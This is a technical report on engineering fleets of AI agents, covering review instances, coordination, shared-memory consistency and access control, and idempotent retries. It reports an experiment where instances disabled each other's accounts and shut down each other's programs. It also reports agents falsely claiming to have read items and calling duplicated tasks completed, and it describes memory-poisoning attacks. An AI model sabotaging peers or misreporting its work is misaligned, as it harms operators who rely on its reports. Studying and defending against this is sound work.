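In Cognition's main example, a second instance reviews the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Yan reports that this works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coding conversation, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to share everything. His reasons are that the reviewer questions choices the coder accepted because of a mistaken instruction, and that models reason better with a shorter context. Devin, which has the user's instructions, then decides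 which findings to act on. Cognition has not published figures for a reviewer that sees the conversation, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

When a smaller model consults a stronger one for advice, Cognition instead has it pass on a fork of its whole conversation, because a selection might leave out something the stronger model needs. Fresh contexts therefore seem to suit checking, while forks seem to suit advice on work in progress.

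Devin can also start "child" Devins to work on parts of a large project. This departs from the one-writer rule unless each part has its own writer. Yan found that parent agents wrongly assumed they shared state with their children, and that children did not pass discoveries on to the rest of the team without extra engineering.

Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, which it published in January 2026, reports that a team of agents uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. In one experiment, agents with separate roles as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it needs, so the instance that writes a feature also writes its tests. In October 2026, Anthropic added that using fewer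 subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

The most relevant measurements come from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one experiment, which resembles Yan's Flappy Bird example, groups of 10 to 80 instances spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game using a shared forum and code repository. Instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of them. Instances of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 instances shared files and still merged most of their work. All the games were bad, including those built by the better-coordinated groups.

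Another experiment measured how dividing information among instances affects their decisions. Anthropic gave four instances facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact went to only one instance. After a discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time. This supports Yan's first premise, but it also shows a weakness of shared transcripts, which don't help with facts that no instance mentions. The test was designed to mislead the groups, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks.

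Parallel work went well where instances could use each other's results without knowing how they were reached. In 2026, Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, reports that the run took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Prove2Me keeps mathematical statements in a tree, linked by proofs that software can check. An instance that uses a theorem needs its exact statement and can ignore the conversation that led to the proof. Similarly, Yan says that earlier large projects, including the C compiler, had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

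### Acting without knowledge of other instances

An instance may have no way of knowing whether others exist. In an Anthropic test, three instances on a shared server each had to rewrite a Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Instances of all the models tested soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. The instances eventually agreed on a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or not at all. In many of the successful runs, the instances left explanations in files or commit messages, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

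An instance that finds an unexpected change should consider that another instance or an employee may have made it for a legitimate reason. It should look for an explanation before reversing the change, and if it finds that the instructions conflict, it should ask the operator to decide.

An instance should expect other instances to make the same choices it does. In Anthropic's early runs of the game experiment, 18 of 30 instances created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, instances sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Adding an instance's own identifier to names prevents duplicates, and waiting a random interval before retrying reduces the number of rejected requests.

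Before acting, an instance should check the current state of the world, because its context may be out of date. In the supplier example, B would reread the ticket and the supplier's record just before sending, and look in the shop's sent mail for an earlier message. It would also leave a note on the ticket, where others are likely to look, such as "B is drafting a message to the supplier about the broken lamps, 10:01, not sent". If A checked the ticket after receiving the employee's instruction, it would learn about B in time to stop it. Once B finished, it would update the note with what it had sent or why it had sent nothing. The note has to make sense to a reader who has never seen B's conversation, as do the hand-off notes that Cursor's workers send to their planners.

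An empty ticket does not prove that nobody else is working on it, since another instance may have acted without leaving a note. Two instances can also check at the same moment, find nothing and both go ahead. Preventing that requires a claim that only one of them can make. In Carlini's compiler project, instances claimed tasks with task files, and the central repository rejected the slower instance's claim. If no such mechanism exists and a duplicate would do harm, as with a message to an outside company, the instance should ask before it acts.

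## Persistent memory used by many instances

Some notes matter for only an hour or so, but fleets also keep records that one instance writes and others read weeks later. If the chat instance stores "customer prefers email", an instance that later opens the customer's file can't ask her what she meant. The record therefore has to show whom it concerns and whether it still holds.

### The life of a memory record

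*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a memory service for fleets of agents. Each record holds its text, the agent that wrote it, its fleet and *tenant* (the organization that rents the service), its visibility, its status, and a link to any record it replaced. A record can also store its fact in three parts, such as "customer 4417", "delivery address" and "12 Mill Lane", so that software can compare two records without interpreting prose.

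An instance can distort a fact when saving it to memory. Suppose the customer writes, "I think the lamp was already scratched when I opened the box." If an instance stores "Lamps arrive scratched", the record omits her doubt, her name, and the fact that she meant one lamp.

A record's *scope* covers who may read it and what it applies to. A half-finished calculation applies to one instance, a return label number to one task, a customer's preference for email to one user, and "the courier does not collect on Sundays" to the whole fleet. Every support instance may need to read the customer's preference, even though it applies only to her. Stores usually enforce who may read a record and leave the model to work out what it applies to. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) proposes a design that treats a record as private if its sharing setting is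 missing or malformed.

Most stores retrieve records whose meaning is close to the query, but this does not show whether a record still holds. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) warns that agents may retrieve relevant records that a later team decision has made invalid. MemClaw is therefore designed to find similar records first, then remove those the reader may not see, deal with outdated versions, attach the origin of each record and rank what remains. Its search returns at most 20 results, so a correct record can still be left out if 20 similar ones rank above it.

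An update can overwrite the old value or keep it and mark it as replaced. Keeping it lets an operator find out later what information an instance had when it acted. Expiry dates suit facts with a known end, such as "on holiday until 14 August". An address has no such date, so the store can only record when somebody last confirmed it. Deleting a record rarely removes everything derived from it.

### Two addresses for one customer

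Suppose the customer emails the shop on Monday and asks for deliveries to 4 Harbour Road. On Wednesday at 10:00 she tells the chat instance that she has moved to 12 Mill Lane, and the instance stores that address. The email instance, which is working through a backlog, reaches Monday's message at 10:05 and stores 4 Harbour Road. At 10:06 a delivery instance looks up her address to book a courier.

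Large stores often keep copies of their data on several machines. A *consistency model* defines what a read may return while those copies differ. With *strong consistency*, once a write has finished, every later read by any instance returns the written value or a newer one. *Eventual consistency* guarantees only that the copies will agree at some point after writes stop. *Read-your-own-writes* guarantees that an instance never reads a value older than one it has written, but the instance may still miss recent writes by other instances.

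In this example, the store had no address for her before Wednesday, any read or write may go to any copy, and under the two weaker models a change can take from a few seconds to ten minutes to reach the other copies. Reads at 10:06 could then return the following.

| Guarantee | Chat instance | Email instance | Delivery instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong consistency | 4 Harbour Road | 4 Harbour Road | 4 Harbour Road |
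| Eventual consistency alone | Either address, or none | Either address, or none | Either address, or none |
| Eventual consistency with read-your-own-writes | 12 Mill Lane, or 4 Harbour Road if that write has arrived | 4 Harbour Road | Either address, or none |

In the last row, the chat and email instances can each check their own write and find it in place, with no sign that they disagree. Strong consistency prevents this disagreement, but here it gives all three instances the old address. It also slows writes, because the copies have to coordinate before a write counts as finished. It covers only single reads and writes, so two instances updating the store credit can still lose an update unless the data store also isolates their transactions.

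Lum and Zhang added a guarantee between these levels to AIOS, a framework that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. Each write about a user gets the next number in that user's sequence. A read notes the highest number issued so far and waits until every write up to that number has finished or failed, but it doesn't wait for writes about other users. After five seconds, the read goes ahead anyway. Lum and Zhang argue that this is acceptable because a missing record only makes an answer less personal. That is reasonable when the record is a preferred writing style, but an agent booking a courier should stop and report that the address may be incomplete.

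Their experiments provide little evidence about the waiting rule. With GPT-4o, answers scored 4.69 out of 5 for their use of the user's profile, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary memory service. Lum and Zhang credit the gap to write ordering and correct identification of users. But they had set the ordinary service to keep every agent's records private, so the answering agent could not see what the others had stored. The gap mostly reflects this lack of access, and none of the published comparisons removes only the waiting rule.

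### Why the latest write can be wrong

When copies disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing one value. A common rule is *latest write wins*, which keeps the value with the latest timestamp. In the example, this rule keeps 4 Harbour Road, even though it is the older address, because the email instance wrote it at 10:05 and the chat instance wrote at 10:00.

Storing the *time of observation*, meaning when the customer made the statement, fixes this case because Monday's email is older than Wednesday's chat, whichever instance processed its message first. A harness can copy this time from the message, so it does not depend on the model.

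The newest observation can also be wrong. Suppose a message arrives on Thursday from an email address the shop has never seen, asking it to send the parcel to 9 Station Street. The sender could be a thief. The record therefore also needs a *source*, such as "signed-in chat, Wednesday 10:00", and the shop needs a rule about *authority*, meaning which sources may change which facts. For example, a signed-in customer may change her address, but an unverified email or an instance's guess from a postcode may only prompt a question. The shop would first discard values from sources that lack authority, then take the newest observation that remains.

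Sometimes both conflicting entries are correct. If the customer wanted one gift sent to her sister's house at 4 Harbour Road, that address applies to that order and the other address applies to the rest. The memory store should then keep both and flag the conflict, and the delivery instance should ask her which address to use before it books the courier.

Yu and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they compare agent memory with computer hardware. A processor's consistency model specifies when and in what order its writes become visible to other processors. Agents need such rules too, along with a way to reconcile conflicting records when they read them. Hardware has no equivalent step because it doesn't interpret the values it stores. Two records such as "She moved to Mill Lane last week" and "Ship to Harbour Road" can contradict each other even when every copy of the memory holds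 both.

Yu and colleagues conclude that nobody has formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. This seems too pessimistic about the order of writes, since database definitions of consistency apply directly to any fact with a fixed name, such as a delivery address. Their conclusion is fair for free-text notes, where software can't identify which records concern the same fact.

### What MemClaw's tests found

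Margalit and colleagues tested how MemClaw's live service handled contradictions in May 2026. For each of 100 facts, such as the region where a program runs, they wrote two conflicting values, once in close succession and once at the same moment. MemClaw accepted both writes in only 90 of the 200 pairs, and in all 90 the newer record replaced the older one within about six seconds.

The duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes. It compares each new text with the stored ones and rejects near-copies before the check for contradictions runs. "The customer's address is 4 Harbour Road" and "The customer's address is 12 Mill Lane" are nearly the same text, so the filter could reject the new address and leave the old one in place without checking whether they conflict. The figure of 206 probably overstates the problem, since many of the rejected texts were exact copies, partly because the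 test sentences varied little. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first whenever a write contains the fact in three parts.

The test counted replacing the older record as correct, so the perfect score on the 90 pairs is a narrower result than it seems. With the two addresses, the same behaviour would mark 12 Mill Lane as outdated. The design calls for resolution rules that take policy into account, but this experiment didn't test them. MemClaw also compares the three-part facts only for properties it treats as having a single value. An early version of the test used a property outside that group, and MemClaw skipped the check without an error.

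The access tests found a more serious fault that let an agent with a low trust level fetch another fleet's record directly if it knew the record's identifier. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the code that answered the request checked only whether the agent and the record belonged to the same tenant. The operator fixed this the next day. In a new test, low-trust agents failed in all 36 attempts to fetch another fleet's records, while agents with permission succeeded in all 36 of theirs.

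Searches also returned records from other fleets. Of 164 searches that should not have returned a certain record, 72 (44%) did, even though each was limited to one fleet. In a separate experiment, none of 80 searches from outside the fleet found its records. Margalit and colleagues do not reconcile the two results. The retest after the fix covered only direct fetches, so it does not show that searches now return records only from the specified fleet.

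To measure how soon new facts become searchable, Margalit and colleagues wrote eight facts and searched for each one repeatedly from the moment its write finished. The first search found every fact, taking a median of 0.83 seconds, about as long as any search. An earlier test program wrote all the facts first and started searching much later, which wrongly suggested a delay of tens of seconds. MemClaw instead makes instances wait for the write to finish. In the strict mode they tested, a write took a median of 1.8 seconds, and under load the slowest 1% of writes took 19 seconds or more. Margalit and colleagues work on the service they tested, used a single tenant, and did not compare the service with any other system.

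### Who may read a record

A fixed label such as "fleet" is too coarse when people have different permissions and those permissions change. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, instead derive access from how a record came about. Each record permanently lists its time, the user it came from, the agents that contributed to it, and the resources they used, such as databases. The operator separately maintains two lists of permissions, one of the agents each user may call and one of the resources each agent may use. When user u works with agent a at time t, the records within reach are

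M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

Here A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to record m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call at time t. R(m) is the set of resources used to produce the record, and R(a, t) is the set that agent a may use at time t. The user must have access to every contributing agent, and the current agent must have access to every resource in R(m).

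Suppose Nadia, an employee of the shop, is allowed to call the support and courier agents but not the finance agent. She is working with the support agent, which is allowed to use the order database and the courier's tracking data.

| Record | Agents behind it | Resources behind it | Can Nadia's support agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp arrived on 3 March | Support | Orders | Yes |
| A neighbour took the parcel | Courier | Tracking | Yes |
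| The customer disputed a charge in January | Finance | Card processor | No, it fails both conditions |
| The shop refunds 8% of lamps | Support, finance | Orders | No, she may not call the finance agent |

If the operator withdraws Nadia's access to the courier agent at noon, she can no longer read the record about the neighbour, because the system applies the rule each time a record is read. Any copy already in an instance's context remains there.

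An operator would have to close two gaps in the rule. The formula does not include the user a record came from, so protecting a user's private records depends on separate policies. Anything written from a record also has to keep that record's history. If the support agent reads a record based on the card processor's data and writes a summary, the summary should list the card processor too. Otherwise, people who could not have read the original may be able to read the summary.

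Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system in simulations. In one, five users could call any of six agents, and half of the questions overlapped between users. Sharing records reduced calls to the underlying resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy stayed above 90% and was slightly lower without sharing. The savings depend on how much users' questions overlap, which the experimenters chose. In another simulation, they granted permissions step by step and then withdrew them. Users reached only what the current permissions allowed. They also warn that the system's language models may occasionally breach its policies.

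Access checks are more dependable when software enforces them than when they rely on a model's judgement. *AIM* (2026), for instance, enforces them in the search index, so a private record never reaches another user's model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers experiments on stores that returned one user's entries to another. Using separate stores, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the results each prevented this.

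### Three ways a bad record spreads

None of these checks establishes that a record is true or that it suits the task of the instance reading it. A bad record can begin as an honest error, a correct statement that instances apply too widely, or an entry someone planted deliberately, and the remedies for these differ.

An *error* is a record that was already wrong when it was written. Suppose the chat instance wrongly stores a customer's address as "21 Mill Lane". The delivery instance uses it in a booking, and a third instance copies it into a summary of the customer's file. A later search finds three records that agree, although two of them only repeat the first. If each record linked to its source, the repetition would be visible. Models correct some false records without such links. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which tested 20 models, reports that planted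 facts did not last if they conflicted with what the model had learned in training. But no model learns a customer's house number in training, so a fleet can't rely on this kind of correction for its own data.

*Benign reuse outside its scope* occurs when an instance applies a record that was correct in its original context to another context where it is wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *No Attacker Needed*. (This is not the group that wrote the position paper on concurrency.) In their example, a hospital employee asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange. When a colleague later asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the stored definition and gives a wrong number.

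The researchers wrote 34 personal conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without it. Two of the three task sets used EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital databases and keeps earlier solutions as examples. The third used a simulated Slack workspace where the agent sees everyone's past conversations. The researchers then tried a filter that rewrites each exchange before storage to remove personal conventions.

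| Tasks | What users share | Results changed without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital data | Earlier questions and code | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital data | Earlier questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | Earlier conversations | 57% | 6% |

The filter worked well on conversations because the convention appeared only in the sentence it removed. In the hospital tasks, the convention also remained in the stored code, for example as a command that rounds every cost, and the agent copied that code. Conventions that shape the whole program, such as the order of its steps, were the hardest to remove. Without the filter, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers with no error message, so the user had no reason to look for a fault.

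These rates do not measure how often shared memory misleads ordinary users, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors and later tasks that resembled them. They also tested only GPT-4o, now an old model. Access control would not have helped, since every user was entitled to read the records. Yang and colleagues propose storing the user, task and scope with each record, and checking the record again before applying it to another user. For code, an instance could write a fresh solution from the cleaned description.

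In *deliberate poisoning*, someone gets an instance to store misleading content so that it influences a later session. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested this with conversation history, stored memory and reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable. Agents that resisted nearly all attacks within one request could still fail when the content took effect during a later, unrelated request, which a test that ends with the session would miss. Across the 20 models in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted content took hold in 20% to 100% of cases, and in none when the test removed the name that tied it to later requests.

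There is less evidence on how poisoned content passes between agents. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single model call chose the actions of two robots. Hostile text that only one robot had observed affected the other in three of five runs in one phase and all five in another. The spread stopped when each robot had its own call, even though they still shared a stored memory. This is weak evidence about memory stores, because there were few runs and the text travelled through a shared prompt. The security survey also describes agents that were given harmful goals by researchers and stored them for later agents to pursue. When the memory tool was switched off, some used shared files instead, so protecting only the official store leaves other paths open.

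The operator has to control who may write to the wider scopes, because read permissions do not stop poisoning. The instance that reads a poisoned record is usually entitled to read it. An instance that has just read a stranger's email could, for example, be allowed to store notes about that ticket but not about the whole fleet. Restricting writes also limits the damage from honest errors.

### What deletion leaves behind

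Suppose the customer asks the shop to delete the address 4 Harbour Road because a former partner lives there. An instance deletes the record, but the address may still be in a summary of her file, a saved delivery route, the contexts of running instances, and backups. Instances may also have acted on it, for example by booking a courier for Friday. Deleting the record doesn't remove these copies or cancel the booking. One of the five rules that Ding and colleagues give for persistent state is that a deletion should extend to everything derived from the record.

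Deleted records can also return. If one copy of the store deletes the address while another is offline, the second copy still has it and may pass it back as if it were new. Databases prevent this by keeping a *tombstone*, a marker that the record was deleted. But a tombstone doesn't stop an instance that read the address before the deletion from storing it again under a new identifier. The store would need a rule against this, such as rejecting any address for this customer whose source is older than her request.

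To find what was derived from a record, the store needs each record to link to the ones it came from. Margalit and colleagues tested such links in MemClaw with 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before. MemClaw traced the last record back to the first in all 50 chains and named the right writer each time. But the test program supplied the links itself, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves links, not that agents would record them. In Khan's experiments with S-Bus, agents often claimed to have used items they had not, which suggests that the harness should log what an instance has read instead of asking it. Such a log also includes records that made no difference, but that is safer than leaving out records that did.

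Deletion also has to follow the links the other way, from the original to everything derived from it, and the right step depends on what was derived. An operator can delete an exact copy, or rebuild a summary of fifty records from the remaining forty-nine. If the operator only removes the address from the finished summary, conclusions that depended on it may remain, just as the hospital agent's rounding rule remained in its code. Cancelling a decision such as the courier booking requires a new action, and somebody has to check whether there is still time.

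When MemClaw replaces an outdated record, the old text stays in the store. This helps an operator trace mistakes, but it does not meet the request of a customer who wants the text deleted. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several people, tests usefulness, access control and deletion together, with 2,218 checks across 91 long scenarios. It found a consistent tension among the three. Storing less information reduces what can leak and what must be deleted, but it also limits the questions the memory can answer.

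### Shared or separate memories

According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share everything, which leaks private information, or give each agent a closed store, which keeps agents from learning from each other.

Sharing memory saves work, as the 61% reduction in resource calls suggests, and lets one correction reach every instance. If the courier changes its collection days, a shared memory needs only one update, whereas instances with separate memories may each have to discover the change. Separate memories limit the damage from errors. If each of 100 instances writes one record and 1% of records are wrong, the fleet has one wrong record on average under either arrangement. All 100 instances may retrieve that record from a shared store, but only one can if the stores are separate. Separate stores also avoid conflicting writes, make deletion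 simpler, and let an instance review another's work without inheriting the other's assumptions.

Instances can share memory selectively. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that shares finished work and its settings but never conversations or reasoning, and keeps a colleague's edits in a draft until they are published. This makes later instances less likely to treat a passing remark as a rule, though finished code can still pass one on. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the decision to promote something to shared memory from the decision about who may read it.

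For a fleet like the shop's, it seems better to keep records private by default and share only facts that have a source, a stated scope and more than one likely reader, such as the courier's collection days. The customer's address doesn't belong in agent memory, because the shop's customer database already has a single field for it, rules about who may change it, and transactions. An instance that needs the address should read it from the database each time. Memory can hold facts the database has no field for, such as the customer's preference for email over calls.

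## Retrying an action without doing it twice

If an instance gets no answer to a read, it can read again. Repeating a write is riskier. Suppose the billing instance asks the card processor to refund €30 for the broken lamp and hears nothing for thirty seconds. The request may have got lost, so the customer has no refund. The processor may have paid, and only its reply got lost. Or the request may still be in the processor's queue and will go through in a few minutes. The instance sees only "timeout" in its context in all three cases, so it can't tell which one happened.

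Such cases add up in a large fleet. If 1,000 instances make 20 writes each and 1% of the writes time out, 200 writes have unknown outcomes. If half of those took effect, retrying all 200 without checking completes the 100 missing writes but creates 100 duplicates, while retrying none leaves 100 writes undone. If every timed-out write is retried without checking, each instance has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995^20) of creating at least one duplicate, so most instances would create none.

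### Delivery guarantees

Engineers distinguish three guarantees. With *at-most-once* execution, the caller sends a request and never repeats it, so the action happens once or not at all. With *at-least-once* execution, the caller repeats the request until it gets a confirmation, so the action may happen several times. With *effectively-once* execution, often called exactly-once, the caller may send the request several times, but the action takes effect only once.

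Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a caller can't guarantee effectively-once execution by itself. Suppose the refund request times out at 10:00. Either it is lost, or the processor will carry it out at 10:20. Until then, every check finds no refund in both cases, so the instance can't tell them apart. If it always replaces a lost request within ten minutes, it will also replace the delayed one, and the customer will get two refunds.

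More generally, let T be the longest the instance takes to complete the task when the request is lost, and let λ be the delay before a change shows up in reads. If the original request executes more than T + λ after the timeout, it produces a duplicate. To avoid duplicates, the instance needs either a known limit on how long a request can remain pending or a service that recognizes repeated requests.

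### What agents do after a timeout

Li tested nine models on a set of simulated services that included billing, email and tickets, in 25,930 runs. The six strongest models usually checked whether a write had taken effect before repeating it. They created duplicates in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was missing, but in 56% when the request was still pending (25% for GPT-6 Astra). Duplicates appeared in 74% of runs when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

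At these rates, the 100 writes that took effect in the fleet example would produce less than one duplicate if every effect were already visible, and about 56 if every request were still pending. The numbers would differ for the real services a fleet uses, but the range shows how much the number of duplicates depends on what a check can detect.

Agents duplicated writes in 13% of cases when they had no way to check them, compared with roughly 30% when they could check but the writes had no protection against repeats. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator, whereas an empty search result seems to have given them false confidence. Under the stricter rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a result such as "No refund found" does not justify a retry on its own. Either the service must guarantee that a repeat has no further effect, or there must be proof that the original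 attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

Waiting before the check works if the delay is short and known. When pending requests always executed after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of Li's runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour avoided duplicates in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

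Instructions reduce duplicates somewhat. Li's tasks ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% where a check could settle whether the action had happened, and from 58% to 71% for pending requests. But when software told GPT-6 Sol it would verify any repeated write, the model asked the operator less often, and its duplicates on pending requests rose from 50% to 71%.

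In 90% of the runs where an agent created a duplicate, it reported the task as completed. The agents' reports would therefore rarely give an operator reason to suspect a duplicate, so the operator has to compare the processor's records with the shop's.

### How idempotency keys work

An *idempotency key* is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. The caller has to create it, because the processor can't tell whether two requests for €30 are one refund sent twice or two refunds. For the lamp, the procedure is as follows:

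1. The harness creates a key for the refund and saves it, with the full request, somewhere that survives a crash.
2. The harness sends the request with the key.
3. The processor looks up the key in its own database. If the key is new, the processor records it, pays the refund and stores the result with the key.
4. If the same request arrives again, the processor returns the stored result without paying again. If the original is still running, the processor lets it finish and gives both requests the same result.
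5. After a set period, the processor deletes the key.

The processor should record the key and the refund in one transaction. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a refund with no key, and a retry would pay it again.

The caller also has to know how long the key lasts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business tools, keeps keys for 24 hours by default. If a task crashes on Friday at 17:00 and an employee restarts it on Monday at 9:00, 64 hours have passed, and the service treats the old key as new.

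Li ran four of the models again with keys available on every write, changing nothing else:

| What went wrong | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service reported an error after acting | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still pending | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

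The agents attached keys in 98% of these runs without any special instruction. They retried pending requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it, or that sent the original request without a key, in which case adding one to the retry can't prevent a duplicate.

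### When a retry gets a new key

An ordinary program sends the same request each time it retries, but a model asked again may write a slightly different one. The billing instance might first give the reason for the refund as "lamp arrived broken" and then as "item damaged in transit". If the harness computes the key from the full request, the two versions have different keys and the customer gets two refunds.

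*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes its key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval. This works if the software resends a saved request with its original key. If the model writes a new request instead, any change in wording or agent produces a new key. With five-minute intervals, even two identical requests sent ten seconds apart have a 3% chance of falling into different intervals and getting different keys.

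*Agent-First Tool API* instead computes the key only from fields that the tool's designer selects. The designer can leave out free text, such as the reason for a refund, but still has to choose the right fields. Suppose the customer's order, number 1182, contained two lamps at €30 each and both arrived broken.

| What the key contains | The model rewords the reason | Another instance takes over | Both lamps need a refund |
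|---|---|---|---|
| The full request | Two refunds for one lamp | Two refunds if the wording differs | One refund missing if the requests match |
| Instance, action, request and time interval | Two refunds for one lamp | Two refunds for one lamp | One refund missing if everything matches |
| Order number and amount | One refund | One refund | One refund missing |
| Order number, lamp 1 or 2, and "refund" | One refund | One refund | Both refunds |

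The last key works because it identifies the intended action rather than one attempt at it. Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. The harness should also save the request, because Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, returns an error when a request reuses a key with different details. Resending the saved request avoids that error and another call to the model.

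Liu and colleagues found another reason not to let the model choose the key. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request and its valid key, and told it clearly that reusing that key was safe. Luna reused it in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key, labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time. The tests covered only four kinds of task, with reasoning turned off, so Luna may do better in normal use. Still, a fleet's logs can easily contain keys from other requests, and the model can't pick the wrong one if the harness attaches the key.

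### What workflow systems repeat after a crash

A crash leaves the same uncertainty as a timeout, because the restarted program may not know whether its last action went through. Operators often run long tasks on *workflow systems*, which save a task's progress so it can continue after a crash. But the saved record can lag behind what has already happened outside the system.

Temporal, a widely used workflow system, runs outside actions in units called *Activities*. According to its documentation, the program running an Activity may finish it and then crash before reporting the result, in which case Temporal runs the Activity again. By default, Temporal retries without limit, which gives at-least-once execution. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains that an operator can get at-most-once execution by allowing only one attempt, but then the action may never happen.

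A retry also repeats the whole Activity. In an example from Temporal's *Activity Definition*, an Activity looks something up in a database, calls another service and writes the result to a file. If only the file write fails, the retry makes the service call again. Temporal therefore recommends smaller Activities. An answer on its forum, *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, suggests recording progress during an Activity so that a retry can skip calls already made. However, the program can still crash after making a call but before recording it.

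LangGraph, a framework for building agents, divides a workflow into *nodes*. Its developer, LangChain, says in *Durable execution* that a workflow resumes at the start of the node where it stopped, not at the exact line of code. Suppose one node asks the model to write a refund request, sends it and updates the ticket. If the program crashes during the update, the resumed node calls the model again and sends the new request, which may be worded differently. A key computed from the wording would then fail to identify the request as a repeat.

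Developers can prevent most of this by putting the model call, the refund and the update in separate *tasks* inside the node. LangGraph stores the result of each finished task and loads it when the node resumes, so the model's original request isn't lost. It reruns any task that started but didn't finish. If the crash happens after the processor pays but before LangGraph stores the result, the refund task runs again and only the key prevents a second payment.

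LangGraph also lets the operator choose when to save progress. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash in the middle loses the record of every step since the last save. In "async" mode, it saves each step while the next one runs, so a crash can lose the record of the step being saved. In "sync" mode, it saves each step before starting the next. This is slower, but the delay seems worthwhile for a workflow that makes payments.

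LlamaIndex, another agent framework, also restarts an interrupted step and does not rerun finished ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a stricter option for its workflow software, in which the software records that a step is starting before running it. If a crash interrupts the step, the software reports an error when it resumes instead of repeating the step. A retry policy can still run the step again, so the operator also has to turn retries off. After a crash, someone then has to check whether the refund went through.

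### The Model Context Protocol's idempotency hint

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's provider can set a label called *idempotentHint* to indicate that it is safe to call the tool again with the same arguments. According to a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, this label is a hint, not a guarantee, and the harness must not rely on it unless the provider is trusted. Without the label, the harness should treat repeats as unsafe, but many providers omit it and some harnesses ignore this default.

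The phrase "the same arguments" excludes a request that the model has reworded. Even an identical repeat can do harm if another instance acts in between. Suppose the billing instance sets the store credit to €50, and the write takes effect but times out. The email instance then adds €10, bringing the credit to €60. If the billing instance repeats its command, the balance goes back to €50 and the customer loses €10. The hint would still be correct, because setting a balance is idempotent. A version check would reject the late repeat.

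The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes retries more common. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the harness must resend the request under a new identifier, so the tool can't use the identifier to recognize a repeat. Under the protocol's transport rules, the tool's server treats the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work "as soon as practical", which may be after a refund has gone out. A harness that followed these rules for a refund tool without a key could therefore issue the same refund twice.

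The revision also changes how a tool requests missing information. The tool returns a question, and the harness sends the original call again with the answer. If a courier tool reserves a van and then requests the customer's phone number, it has to store the reservation, or the repeated call will make another. According to US National Security Agency guidance cited in the newsletter of TinyFish, a software company, idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Li suggests adding a standard idempotency key to the protocol.

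### Two instances with the same task

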